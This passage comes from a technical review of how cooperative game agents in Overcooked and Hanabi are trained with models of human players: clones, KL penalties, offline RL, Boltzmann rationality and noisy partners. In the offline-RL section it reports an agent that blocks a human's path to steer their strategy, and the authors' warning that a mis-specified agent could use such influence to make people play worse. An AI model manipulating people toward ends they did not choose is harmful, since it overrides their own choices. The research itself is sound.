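Testing with a held-out clone catches some of this. The held-out clone learned from different games, so it probably won't make the same accidental mistake with the dishes, but it will share any fault that comes from the common design. For example, both clones take a random action when stuck, which often unblocks the path, so an agent that doesn't give way tends to get past either clone quickly. PPO-BC's tendency to keep to the shorter path in Coordination Ring could be partly a response to this rule, and testing with a held-out clone that follows the same rule would not reveal that.

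Yang and colleagues trained one plain clone on recordings from several kitchens and used it to train an agent for many kitchens. When playing with simulated people, this agent scored lower than a self-play agent, the reverse of the 2019 result. The clone's task was harder than in 2019, when each clone had to cover only one kitchen and had hand-designed inputs.

Their remedy assumes that people play more like a perfect player than like someone pressing keys at random. They first train a self-play agent across many kitchens, then copy its network weights into the clone and continue training on the human records. Because the clone starts with the self-play agent's cooking skills, the human data is needed only to train it in how people differ from a good player. In states missing from the human records, the clone can fall back on competent play. Agents trained with these clones scored higher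 than agents from any other method in the comparison.

Yang and colleagues tested this method only with simulated people. It could also bring back some of the original problem, because the clone may keep the self-play agent's private conventions where human data is scarce. An agent trained with the clone would then learn to expect those conventions from people.

### A partner that never adapts

Even a clone that predicted every recorded action correctly would not capture how people adapt as they get to know a new partner. Because the 2019 clone never adapts, training with it does not reward PPO-BC for behavior such as being predictable so that its partner can learn to work around it.

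*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, includes a study in which people played repeated games of Overcooked with an AI partner. Over time, the people delivered a larger share of the dishes and left more of the onion work to the AI, but the total score did not noticeably change. A clone trained on their early games would mispredict who delivers the dishes in later games, and the scores alone would not reveal the error.

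### What became of the proposed remedies

The most direct remedy Carroll and colleagues proposed was to keep retraining the clone on new games between people and the current agent, as described in the previous section. This targets the agent's exploitation of the clone's errors, because the new games show what people do in the states the agent leads them into. No published Overcooked study appears to have run this loop.

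Cost is an obstacle to retraining the clone on new human games, but the 2019 user study had already produced enough data for a first round. If a third of the 60 people played with PPO-BC, they provided about 8,000 human actions per kitchen before the researchers removed any games, compared with about 18,000 in each clone's share of the original recordings. Carroll and colleagues did not use the new games to retrain the clone.

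Knott and colleagues tested three of the other proposed changes to training with a clone: a partner with a hand-designed planning process, a population of human models, and games that start from states people had reached. They judged the agents by dozens of small tests, each with one clearly right answer. In one, the partner stops moving and the agent should deliver the soup itself. No trained agent passed more than 65 per cent. The tests were feasible, since the hand-designed partner, at its most capable setting, passed 86 per cent of those about unusual kitchen states and, among tests that required no memory, 95 per cent of those about unusual partners.

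Varied starting states made the agents more robust in these tests but lowered their average reward in ordinary games. Knott and colleagues conclude that average reward is a poor measure of how an agent copes with rare situations. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues found large gains from varied starting states, but they measured how well artificial agents played with each other. In 2024, Liang and colleagues extended the idea of using several human models by replacing PPO-BC's single clone with a generative model of many partners.

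Carroll and colleagues also suggested letting the agent adjust to each person during use. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), the agent plays Counter Circuit with somebody, updates itself from their actions, and plays again. Only two of the methods compared reached 20 points, the value of a single soup, in the second game.

Two later projects deal with people who adapt as they play. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains an agent directly on a fixed set of human games, without a practice partner. It treats the person's strategy as something the agent can affect. For example, putting a plate on a counter near them might prompt them to pick it up and collect the soup. *NestRL* (2026) trains agents with adaptive partners in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

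Carroll and colleagues' last proposal, training one agent to play in any kitchen, might make clones unnecessary, because the variety might force self-play to discover the general habits that people use. Jha and colleagues showed that this helps a good deal but does not remove private conventions. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a population of self-play agents across generated kitchens, then trained a final agent with that population. In their study with 73 people, the final agent scored higher than the five other agents, although it had never trained in either test kitchen or used human records. PPO-BC was not one of the five, so the study does not show whether training with a clone would have worked as well.

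## Using human records to constrain the agent's own policy

One way to stop an agent from exploiting the clone it practises with is to reuse the human records to limit how far the agent's own play departs from human play. Human-regularized reinforcement learning still rewards the agent for scoring, but penalizes it for actions that people rarely choose.

### The penalty and its solution

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, define the agent's goal as its expected reward minus this penalty. For a single decision, let h(a) be the probability that the clone gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the total reward the agent expects after taking it. The agent chooses its own probabilities, π(a), to maximize

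*Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖h)*

where

*KL(π‖h) = Σ_a π(a) · ln[π(a) / h(a)]*

The KL divergence is zero when the agent's probabilities match the clone's. It grows as the agent assigns more probability to actions that the clone rarely takes.

The best policy has a simple form:

*p(a) = h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z*

Z is the sum of h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all the actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange to get Q(a) = λ ln p(a) − λ ln h(a) + λ ln Z. Put that in place of Q(a) in the objective, and the terms with h(a) cancel, leaving

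*λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖p)*

The agent can't change the first part. The second part is a penalty that is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the best choice. In a full game, Q(a) must also include later penalties, but the formula keeps the same form.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and people choose them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so they mostly choose the worst one.

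| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average value | KL from clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0 |
| λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 1.38 | 0.002 |
| λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 2.91 | 2.5 |
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

At λ = 10, the agent acts almost exactly like the clone, while at λ = 0.25 it almost entirely ignores human behavior. Between these values, both people's habits and the points affect its choices. People choose action 1 fourteen times as often as action 3, but action 3 is worth 2 more points, so the agent is equally likely to choose either when exp(2/λ) = 14, or λ ≈ 0.76.

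The right λ therefore depends on how a game awards points. If one action is worth a point more than another, a λ of 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. In Overcooked a soup is worth 20 points, so the same λ would multiply the odds of an action that gains a whole soup by 485 million, and the penalty would hardly matter. But if the clone gives an action zero probability, the agent will never take it, however much it is worth.

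### How to choose λ

The agent keeps the clone's errors along with its habits if λ is too large, and can exploit the clone again if λ is too small. Designers usually have to train or run the agent at several values of λ, then check how well it predicts human moves it has not seen and how well it scores.

An agent can become stronger and predict human moves better at the same time. Jacob and colleagues trained a chess clone on roughly 10 million games by players rated 1900 to 1999, then added a search that looks ahead before each move. A setting equivalent to λ controls how strongly the search is pulled towards the clone's choices. The clone alone predicted 53.2 per cent of the moves of players at that level. As the researchers weakened the pull, accuracy rose to 54.3 per cent and then fell to 52.4. In Go, it rose from 57.8 per cent to 58.5 and then fell to 57.1. At some settings the search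 won more than 90 per cent of its games against the clone and still predicted human moves better than the clone did.

This is probably because people plan ahead and a clone does not, so a little planning makes the clone more human. Accuracy also peaked with a stronger pull towards the clone for chess players rated 1100 to 1199 than for those rated in the 1900s. These games are competitive, so the results do not show that these agents would make better teammates.

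### A stronger human model in Hanabi

The main tests with teammates come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colours or ranks of their cards. They score a point for each card played in the right order, up to 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero. Experienced players use hints to convey more than their literal content, so an agent with unfamiliar conventions can easily mislead them.

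*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Its method, piKL3, applies the penalty three times.

The researchers first built a better practice partner, because a clone of a mixed group of players plays at a middling level and gives an agent little practice with strong players. They had a search program estimate Q for each possible move and then choose using the formula above, with the clone as h. They varied λ, mostly between about 1 and 10, to make the program play at different strengths. Generating 250,000 games this way took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They then trained a new clone on those games, with the strength setting as an input, so that it could play at any of the levels. Paired with itself, the new clone averaged 21.81 at the weakest setting and 22.66 at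 the strongest, compared with 19.72 for the original clone.

Next they trained an agent as a best response to this partner. At each turn the agent takes the action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln h(a), where h is still the original clone and λ is 0.1. If people choose one move 100 times as often as another, the agent takes the rarer move only if it is worth at least 0.46 points more (0.1 × ln 100). The agent therefore follows human habit when moves are close in value, but it can still correct a mistake that loses half a point or more.

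Finally, they added a search during play to catch the agent's severe errors in situations absent from its training. This search used a λ of 2 and kept the agent close to its own trained policy rather than to the clone.

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with the Hanabi equivalent of PPO-BC, an unregularized best response to the original clone. The best-response agent averaged 23.19 with the clone, even though the clone averaged only 19.72 with itself. The researchers suspected that the agent was exploiting the clone's flaws. They then recruited 56 testers, who each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which.

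| Testers | With a human expert | With the unregularized agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents were better partners than the human experts overall, though expert testers did best with another expert. The difference between the two agents, about 25 points over 56 games, is not significant. The averages and standard errors imply that most of those points came from a single game, in which one of the two newcomers scored 20 with piKL3. Beginners and intermediate players scored slightly lower with piKL3 than with the unregularized agent.

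Hu and colleagues had expected piKL3 to help most with strong players, so they invited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the agents. The experts averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the other agent (p = 0.097). They reached the perfect score in 32 per cent of games with piKL3 and 23 per cent with the other (p = 0.058). Both results favour piKL3, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the experts knew which agent they were playing with. The team also lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so any benefit could come mainly from the stronger practice partner or the search, and little from the penalty during training.

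### The 2025 Hanabi challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues give much clearer evidence about the penalty itself. They wanted human-like test partners for their 2025 challenge, so they collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, where the recorded players all used a documented family of conventions. They trained clones on most of these games, then improved the clones by self-play with PPO. At each update, training lowered

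*(1 − λ) · PPO loss + λ · KL(h‖π)*

Here λ ranges from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with those in piKL3. The KL divergence is also reversed, so it penalizes the agent most for dropping actions that people take, whereas the earlier version penalizes it most for adding actions that people avoid. The exponential formula does not apply here.

Regularized training made the clones far more reliable. Before it, two three-player clones scored zero in 76 and 66 per cent of their games with copies of themselves. Afterwards, both did so in less than half a per cent. But the trained players predicted human moves slightly less well than the original clones.

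To measure the effect of λ, the researchers trained eight two-player agents from the same clone, varying only λ. The clone predicted 67.4 per cent of human moves in games set aside for testing.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games in 5,000 | Zero scores in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
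| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

With λ at 0 or 0.01, the agents scored well above the clone in self-play but did badly when paired with it. They had started with human conventions but drifted into private ones. With λ at 0.30, a few total failures returned, and these became more common at higher values. The average self-play score was highest, at 23.42, with λ at 0.13, and perfect games were most common at 0.20. The agents played well and still resembled people across a fairly wide middle range of λ.

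These agents learned from a very large set of records, but entrants in the challenge get only 1,000 training games for each number of players, plus a smaller validation set. Dizdarević and colleagues trained several agents under this limit and paired them with the test partners for 1,000 games.

| Method | Human games for training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
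| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Regularized PPO | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play PPO | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The top two-player agent used no human records. It was trained with off-belief learning, which teaches an agent to play without assuming that its partner's moves follow any private convention. Regularized PPO scored almost seven points less than the unregularized best response with two players and about two points more with three. The two-player result is surprising because the test partners were also trained with regularized PPO, which should have favoured an agent trained the same way.

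Regularized PPO was also much better than the best response at predicting human moves, with a loss of 0.96 against 10.82 in the two-player game. An agent can therefore choose moves more as people do and still be the worse partner. One reason may be that the clone used to anchor regularized PPO was weak. Another may be that regularized PPO practised with copies of itself, while the best response practised with the clone. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset averaged 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, which suggests that the shortage of data explains much of the low scores. All the partners were artificial, and Dizdarević and colleagues say their test partners still need to play with people.

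### A language model in place of the clone

When there are few human records, a designer could instead describe in words how people like to play. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a language model to turn such an instruction into the policy h. One instruction told the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner had just hinted, and another used rank instead of colour. For each pair of a partner's last move and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply. They gave higher probability to the replies that got a yes, and penalized the agent for departing from these probabilities.

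The language model received only the partner's last move as input. It didn't need to play Hanabi well, because the agents learned the game through reinforcement learning. They scored about as well in self-play as agents trained without the penalty, but they used colour or rank hints as instructed.

Ten people then played one game with each of three agents. They averaged 9.80 with an ordinary agent, 7.80 with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and 18.70 with an instructed agent whose instruction they had read. There was no sign that the penalty alone made the agent easier to play with. The large gain came when people also knew the convention, which is easy to explain when an agent is trained to follow a sentence. But this was a small study of an early language model, and it did not test giving people a written description of the ordinary agent.

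### No direct test in Overcooked

The studies of teammates described so far in this section all used Hanabi. No published study appears to have trained an Overcooked agent with a KL penalty towards a cloned player, so the penalty's value there can only be inferred.

The penalty could discourage plans that exploit the clone, such as leaving dishes on an unused counter in the previous section's invented example. That plan earned 30 points more with the clone than an ordinary plan did. Suppose it includes ten moves per game that the clone would each make 1 per cent of the time. The penalty for those moves is 10 × λ × ln 100, or about 46λ. If the ordinary plan incurs almost no penalty, it becomes the better choice when λ is above about 0.65.

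The amount of data is a worry, because Liang and colleagues assume that an Overcooked designer has 20 to 50 game records, compared with thousands for Hanabi. But Overcooked games are much longer. The 14 games that Zhang and colleagues used to train a Cramped Room clone contain about 34,000 human actions, while a thousand two-player Hanabi games contain about 65,000 moves. In practice, the gap is wider than two to one, because many Overcooked actions are just the next step of a walk. Even so, Overcooked clones cook about as well as an average person in three of the five original kitchens, while the Hanabi clone trained on 1,000 games could barely play.

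The penalty could also be harmful because, as Yu and colleagues pointed out, the clones have a narrow range of play. A player who never delivers soup needs a partner who makes every delivery, but if the clone always shares the work, the penalty would discourage the agent from making them all.

A policy pulled towards a clone of human play would have to be tested with real people. Liang and colleagues decline to judge PPO-BC by its score with a held-out clone, because an agent trained with one clone can exploit another, and a similar concern applies here.

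### Learning directly from recorded games

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns which actions lead to reward from a fixed set of recorded games, without a simulator or a practice partner. Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan applied this method to Overcooked in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They wanted an agent that could steer a partner who was playing poorly towards better play.

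Each recorded step contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards r plus 0.99 times the value of the next state, so reward gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it. The danger lies in actions that nobody took. Their values are guesses, the agent picks the highest guess, and no new game ever corrects it. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty:

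*α · [ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]*

Suppose there are six actions. Five of them, including the recorded one, have a value of 10, and an untried action has a mistaken value of 14. The penalty is 4.1α, and training reduces it mainly by lowering the 14. If the recorded action is the one worth 14, the penalty is only 0.09α. The penalty has the same form as a clone's cross-entropy loss, with the values in place of the network's outputs. So offline reinforcement learning also pulls the agent towards recorded play, but the agent can depart from it when doing so earns enough extra reward.

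The agent can learn a way of influencing people that appears in none of the games. In one game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on the counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, drops their onion and goes to collect the soup. Suppose a soup delivered by the partner is worth 40 points and arrives 15 steps after the plate is within reach. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, having the plate nearby is worth 40 × 0.99¹⁵, or about 34 points, and putting it there is worth almost as much. If the agent could instead deliver a soup itself in ten steps for 20 points, worth about 18 now, it does better to leave the plate for its partner.

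For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded people playing 20 games of 1,200 steps each for the ordinary score. In five more games, one player got a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player did not know about the reward. They then changed the rewards in these records to create new tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages, a soup counted double if the human delivered it. In Forced Coordination, a soup counted double if it contained only tomatoes. Someone playing for the ordinary score would do badly at either task.

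Ten people played with the agents, and each agent played 30 games of 400 steps on each layout. The offline agent outscored a behavior-cloned agent, another cloned from only the ten highest-scoring games, and an agent trained with a population of self-play partners. In one game, the offline agent left a plate near the human, who put down an onion and collected the soup. The paper shows the scores only in charts.

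Rewards were also much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were coordinating better. But almost any pair would deliver more soups near the end, because the kitchen starts empty.

### Steering somebody's strategy

A second experiment tested whether the agent could change a person's plan and notice the change. The researchers recorded another 20 games in each of two kitchens where players can block each other: Counter Circuit and a more open version of Asymmetric Advantages. Tomato soups counted double. One player knew this, and the other knew only that they were missing some information.

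A network encoded the partner's current strategy as eight numbers, based on the last four states. It learned this encoding by predicting the partner's next action from the numbers, and the agent then used them to estimate the value of its own actions. In one game, the agent stood between the human and the onions until the human turned towards the tomatoes. The agent then went back to cooking.

With the same ten people, this agent scored much higher than one that saw only the current state. It also beat an agent with the same history but no separate training in predicting the partner. The researchers then paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions, whatever its partner did, and the scores were roughly equal. This is good evidence that this agent's advantage with people came from changing what they did.

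Hong and colleagues did not compare their method with PPO-BC, so their study does not show which would score higher. Because Overcooked has a simulator, a designer with the same records could instead train a clone and let an agent practise with it.

### Familiar play and better play

A KL penalty keeps the agent's play close to the human records, which should make the agent easier for people to read. But the agent may also copy people's mistakes. If the recorded players in Counter Circuit passed an onion across the counter only one time in 100, each pass would add a penalty of about 4.6λ, or 14λ for a soup of three onions. With a large enough λ, the agent would carry the onions the long way round, as the players did. Lowering λ lets it pass them, but also makes it easier for the agent to adopt habits that confuse people.

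Offline reinforcement learning uses the records more as evidence of how people respond. The agent can combine parts of several poor games into a plan better than any of them, as it did with the plate. It can also learn to stand in someone's way. The study measured the score, so it does not show whether people understood what the agent was doing or minded it.

In these tests the agent's objective correctly ranked which soups were worth more. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use the same influence to make people play worse, and suggest that such agents should account for their own uncertainty. A strong KL penalty would limit this influence wherever the recorded players rarely exerted it themselves.

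## Modelling human error as noise or as a consistent flawed policy

A designer without recordings of people can instead start from the game's reward and assume that people try to earn it but make mistakes. The designer then has to decide whether those mistakes are random each time or whether the same person keeps making the same ones.

### Boltzmann rationality

The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. In the form used in *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025), the probability of action a in state s is

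*π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))*

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a player can expect after taking action a and playing perfectly from then on. The number β sets how rational the player is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large the player almost always takes the best one. The KL penalty in the previous section leads to the same formula if the policy h gives every action equal probability and β is 1/λ.

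Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 5 points, and β is 1. A Boltzmann-rational person takes them about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the time. Somebody who took the best route just as often but otherwise chose at random would take each of the others about 14 per cent of the time. Boltzmann rationality therefore makes small mistakes common and large ones rare, which is plausible.

A problem with modelling human error as noise is that it treats each mistake as independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the Boltzmann formula to whole games, so that a game's probability rises exponentially with its total reward, and shows that this still amounts to a single fixed policy. Its predictions depend only on the current state, so they don't adapt to the player's earlier behaviour.

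Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the shortest. The person takes route A for four days. The Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, although most observers would expect A. Laidlaw and Dragan also found players in the 2019 Overcooked recordings who returned to the same state several times in a game and took the same poor action each time.

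Some researchers have tried to make the formula more flexible. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the state, which could suit a player who cooks well but gets flustered in a narrow corridor. The mistakes are still independent, though. The best action is still the most likely one as long as β is positive, so this version cannot describe the person who always takes route A. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) combines the formula with an estimate of the rewards that becomes more accurate over time. A beginner in this model can keep preferring the wrong action until the estimate improves, so some mistakes repeat.

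### What ten left turns reveal

Suppose a player can turn left or right at a junction and has turned left ten times. If each turn is independent noise with even odds, the chance of another left is still 50 per cent.

Now suppose instead that each player has their own left-turning rate q, and that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. A player with rate q turns left ten times in a row with probability q¹⁰, so the ten turns make high rates much more plausible. The chance that the next turn is left is

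*∫ q · q¹⁰ dq / ∫ q¹⁰ dq = (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12*

or about 92 per cent. Both models predict 50 per cent for the first turn. But ten lefts in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024 under independent noise, and 1 in 11 if players have their own rates.

The choice of model affects what an agent can learn in training, because an agent has no reason to learn to watch its partner unless its practice partners have habits. Suppose the agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses which way its partner will turn. With the noisy partner, it can average at most half a point per turn, however closely it watches. With partners who have their own rates, an agent that worked out each one's usual direction would average three quarters of a point.

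### A distribution over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann idea to policies instead of actions or games. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, the probability that a person follows policy π is

*p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))*

where J(π) is the expected total reward. The person in effect draws one policy and keeps it for the whole game. A policy with one small, consistent flaw earns almost as much as a perfect one, so it remains plausible. As the player acts, the model gives more weight to the policies that fit those actions.

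The model also has a parameter, α, that sets its starting assumption about how consistent people are within a single state. With two actions and α = 1, every left-turning rate is equally likely, as in the junction example. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2, which gives more weight to people who nearly always do the same thing in the same state. If reward is ignored, observing one left turn then raises the predicted chance of another to 86 per cent, compared with 67 per cent at α = 1.

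A policy specifies how to act in every state of the kitchen, so there are too many possible policies to list and weigh. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a latent variable z, a list of 1,000 random numbers. A neural network takes the state and z and gives a probability for each action. Each draw of z, kept fixed for a game, produces a different consistent player. In a simpler apple-picking world, they used only two numbers. After training, one controlled which way the player went round an obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way it went on the way back.

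Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of

*β · J(π) − d(π)*

over random draws of z. The first term rewards policies that score well. On its own, it would push every z towards the same good policy. The second term prevents this by using another network, the discriminator, which looks at ten states and actions at a time. It learns to tell the policies being trained from random policies drawn using α, and d(π) is high when it can easily do so. The trained policies therefore have to score well while staying about as varied as the random ones. None of this requires human records, but it does require a known reward.

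In Overcooked, both cooks used the same network and the same z when the researchers computed the distribution. J(π) is therefore the score of two cooks with identical habits, so a habit that works only with a partner who shares it can still count as good play.

### Predicting people and training a partner

To turn the distribution into predictions, Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies and had each play a game. They then trained a network on these games to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. They tested it on recordings of human pairs in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination.

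| Model of the player | Human games used in training, per kitchen | Prediction of real players |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | none | no better than random |
| Boltzmann rationality | none | no better than random |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | none | nearly as good as the clone |
| Clone | roughly eight (six in Forced Coordination) | best overall |

The policy distribution adapts to a player by using their earlier actions in the same game to predict their next ones. Laidlaw and Dragan also checked some of their settings against human play and found that α = 0.2 predicted people's actions better than α = 1.

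They describe the clone as needing vastly more data, which is true in relative terms, but eight recorded games of about three minutes each add up to less than half an hour of play. Needing less data would matter more in a task where recording people is expensive, or where the designer needs models for hundreds of kitchens.

The prediction scores can mislead because most of the recorded human actions were "stay", and a model can score well by predicting that people will do nothing. Laidlaw and Dragan tried a version without any information about the reward, and it seemed to predict about as well as the clone until they removed the "stay" actions. Boltzmann rationality improved with those actions removed, but the policy distribution and the clone still did better. The clone predicted the correct action slightly more often than the policy distribution.

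Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents, drawing a new partner policy from the distribution for each game. When paired with a held-out clone, these agents scored consistently higher than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. They came close to an agent trained like PPO-BC, but did not beat it in Forced Coordination. As in the 2019 study, testing with a held-out clone probably favours PPO-BC. No people played with any of the agents.

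One result that fits the theory poorly is that agents with a memory of their partner's actions did not do much better than agents without it. Laidlaw and Dragan had added the memory so that agents could adapt to their partner's habits. They suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. Another reason could be that the test partner was a clone that averages the habits of several people, which leaves less for an agent to learn. Either way, the experiment did not show that an agent can learn to work around someone's consistent mistakes.

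### E3T and random actions

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use a much simpler partner. Their method, E3T, mixes the agent's own policy with random actions:

*partner's policy = (1 − ε) · agent's policy + ε · random policy*

At ε = 0.5, the partner acts like a copy of the agent half the time and picks one of the six actions at random the other half. A random pick matches the copy's choice one time in six, so the partner departs from that choice in about five of every 12 steps. The copy improves along with the agent, and this method doesn't require training a pool of partners first.

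E3T also trains a network to predict the partner's next action from the partner's last five moves, and gives this prediction to the agent. The copy of the agent that acts as its training partner gets a random prediction instead. This makes the copy's behaviour more varied, and Yan and colleagues point out that some people may also ignore their AI partner's actions.

E3T was compared with self-play, population-based training and two methods that first train a pool of partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP) fills its pool with self-play agents, including early training checkpoints as low-skill partners. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards the pool for varied play.

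| Method | Hours to train one agent | Average score with human clones |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Population-based training | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| FCP | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| MEP | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

E3T took about a tenth of MEP's training time on Cramped Room and scored 24 points more on average across the five original layouts.

Yan and colleagues then had 20 people play a total of 600 one-minute games with E3T and MEP. E3T scored higher on average across the layouts, and people rated it as more intelligent and more cooperative in every layout. The paper's chart also shows E3T ahead of self-play, FCP and other methods, but the team took those scores from earlier studies with different participants, so only the comparison with MEP is direct.

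E3T trains without human records, but records still had some influence on the study because, for both methods, the team picked the agents that had scored best with human clones. The team also set ε to 0.5 in four kitchens and to 0 in Forced Coordination, where adding noise had not helped. The cooks depend on each other there, so a partner who acts randomly half the time leaves the agent with very little reward to learn from. With ε at zero, E3T differs from ordinary self-play only in its action predictor and the copy's random input, so its good score in that kitchen is not evidence that training with noisy partners helps.

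Noise helped in the other four kitchens, even without the predictor. Yan and colleagues also tried noise alone in a three-player football game. Self-play teams scored in 79 per cent of attempts in training, but in only 7 per cent when the players came from separate training runs. With noise, the figures were 76 and 49 per cent. The researchers trained only three policies with each method, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

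They also prove that when an agent trained with a noisy partner later plays with the noiseless policy, it scores at most 4rε/(1 − γ)² points below that policy's score in self-play, where r is the largest reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. But with r = 20, ε = 0.5 and a typical γ of 0.99, the limit is 400,000 points, which is too large to guarantee anything useful at the noise levels they used.

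### What random actions can and cannot represent

Random actions are a reasonable model of slips such as pressing the wrong key, hesitating or taking an unnecessary step. They also push both cooks into situations that self-play would never reach. Gessler and colleagues traced most coordination failures in Overcooked to situations missing from training, so noise could help a lot even if people rarely make mistakes at random.

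But random actions are a poor model of even an ordinary pause. At ε = 0.5, the chance of a random "stay" is 1 in 12 per step. If the copy would have kept moving, the chance that the partner stands still for five given steps is about 1 in 250,000. Five steps take less than a second at the speed Laidlaw and Dragan give for the game.

Random actions also average out over a game, so every practice partner is about equally clumsy. Over 400 steps, the partner departs from the copy's choices about 167 times, and in 95 per cent of games it does so between roughly 147 and 186 times. Real players differ far more. Noise also can't represent a player who never uses the bottom pot or doesn't know that they can pass onions across a counter.

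Apart from the noise, the partner also still follows the agent's own plan. If the agent goes clockwise round the ring, its partner goes clockwise too, with some mistakes. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* includes a test of ten E3T agents per kitchen, and they seem to have kept their private conventions. In Coordination Ring they averaged 181 points with copies of themselves but 98 with each other, and in Counter Circuit they averaged 121 and 38.

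Yet Jha and colleagues found that E3T scored highest with people in those same two kitchens. People may have done much of the adapting, since participants rated E3T as less adaptive than the agents trained across many kitchens and collided with it more often. E3T also scored zero with artificial partners in all 100 new kitchens that Jha and colleagues tried, so whatever it learns about coordination seems tied to one layout.

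### Consistent flaws without human records

*State Blocking* is another way to give partners consistent flaws. During training, the method picks a state from earlier games and penalizes a simulated partner for getting close to it. The partner still has to cook, so it learns a consistent way to do so while avoiding that state. The agent isn't told which state the partner is avoiding, and it trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

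Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, and a partner who avoids them is useless. The method therefore chooses the state to avoid with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV), where ΔV is the reward lost by avoiding it. During training, β rises from 0 to 1, so the choice starts out uniformly random and shifts towards flaws that lose little reward. The Boltzmann policy distribution similarly gives more weight to consistent mistakes that lose little reward.

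In Counter Circuit, separately trained agents averaged 168 points with each other. When the researchers removed the flawed partners, the average fell to 38, the same as E3T's. Since the method also uses E3T's random actions and action predictor, this is good evidence that adding consistently flawed partners improves coordination more than noise alone, at least when agents play with each other.

In the 40-person study, agents trained this way outscored all the others in all five kitchens. They also had fewer collisions per delivery, and people rated the teamwork as smoother. When the researchers tested training without flawed partners, they did not include people, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from the flaws. They also did not check whether people's habits resemble avoiding a particular state. The flawed partners still play for the game's score, so they don't represent people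 who seem to want something else.

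## Modelling human bias as a hidden reward

A person may play well but aim for something other than the score. Yu and colleagues model this player as pursuing a different reward, which the agent cannot see. Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), needs no recordings of people. It generates many such rewards, trains a simulated partner on each, and then trains the agent with all of these partners.

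### A player who prefers tomatoes

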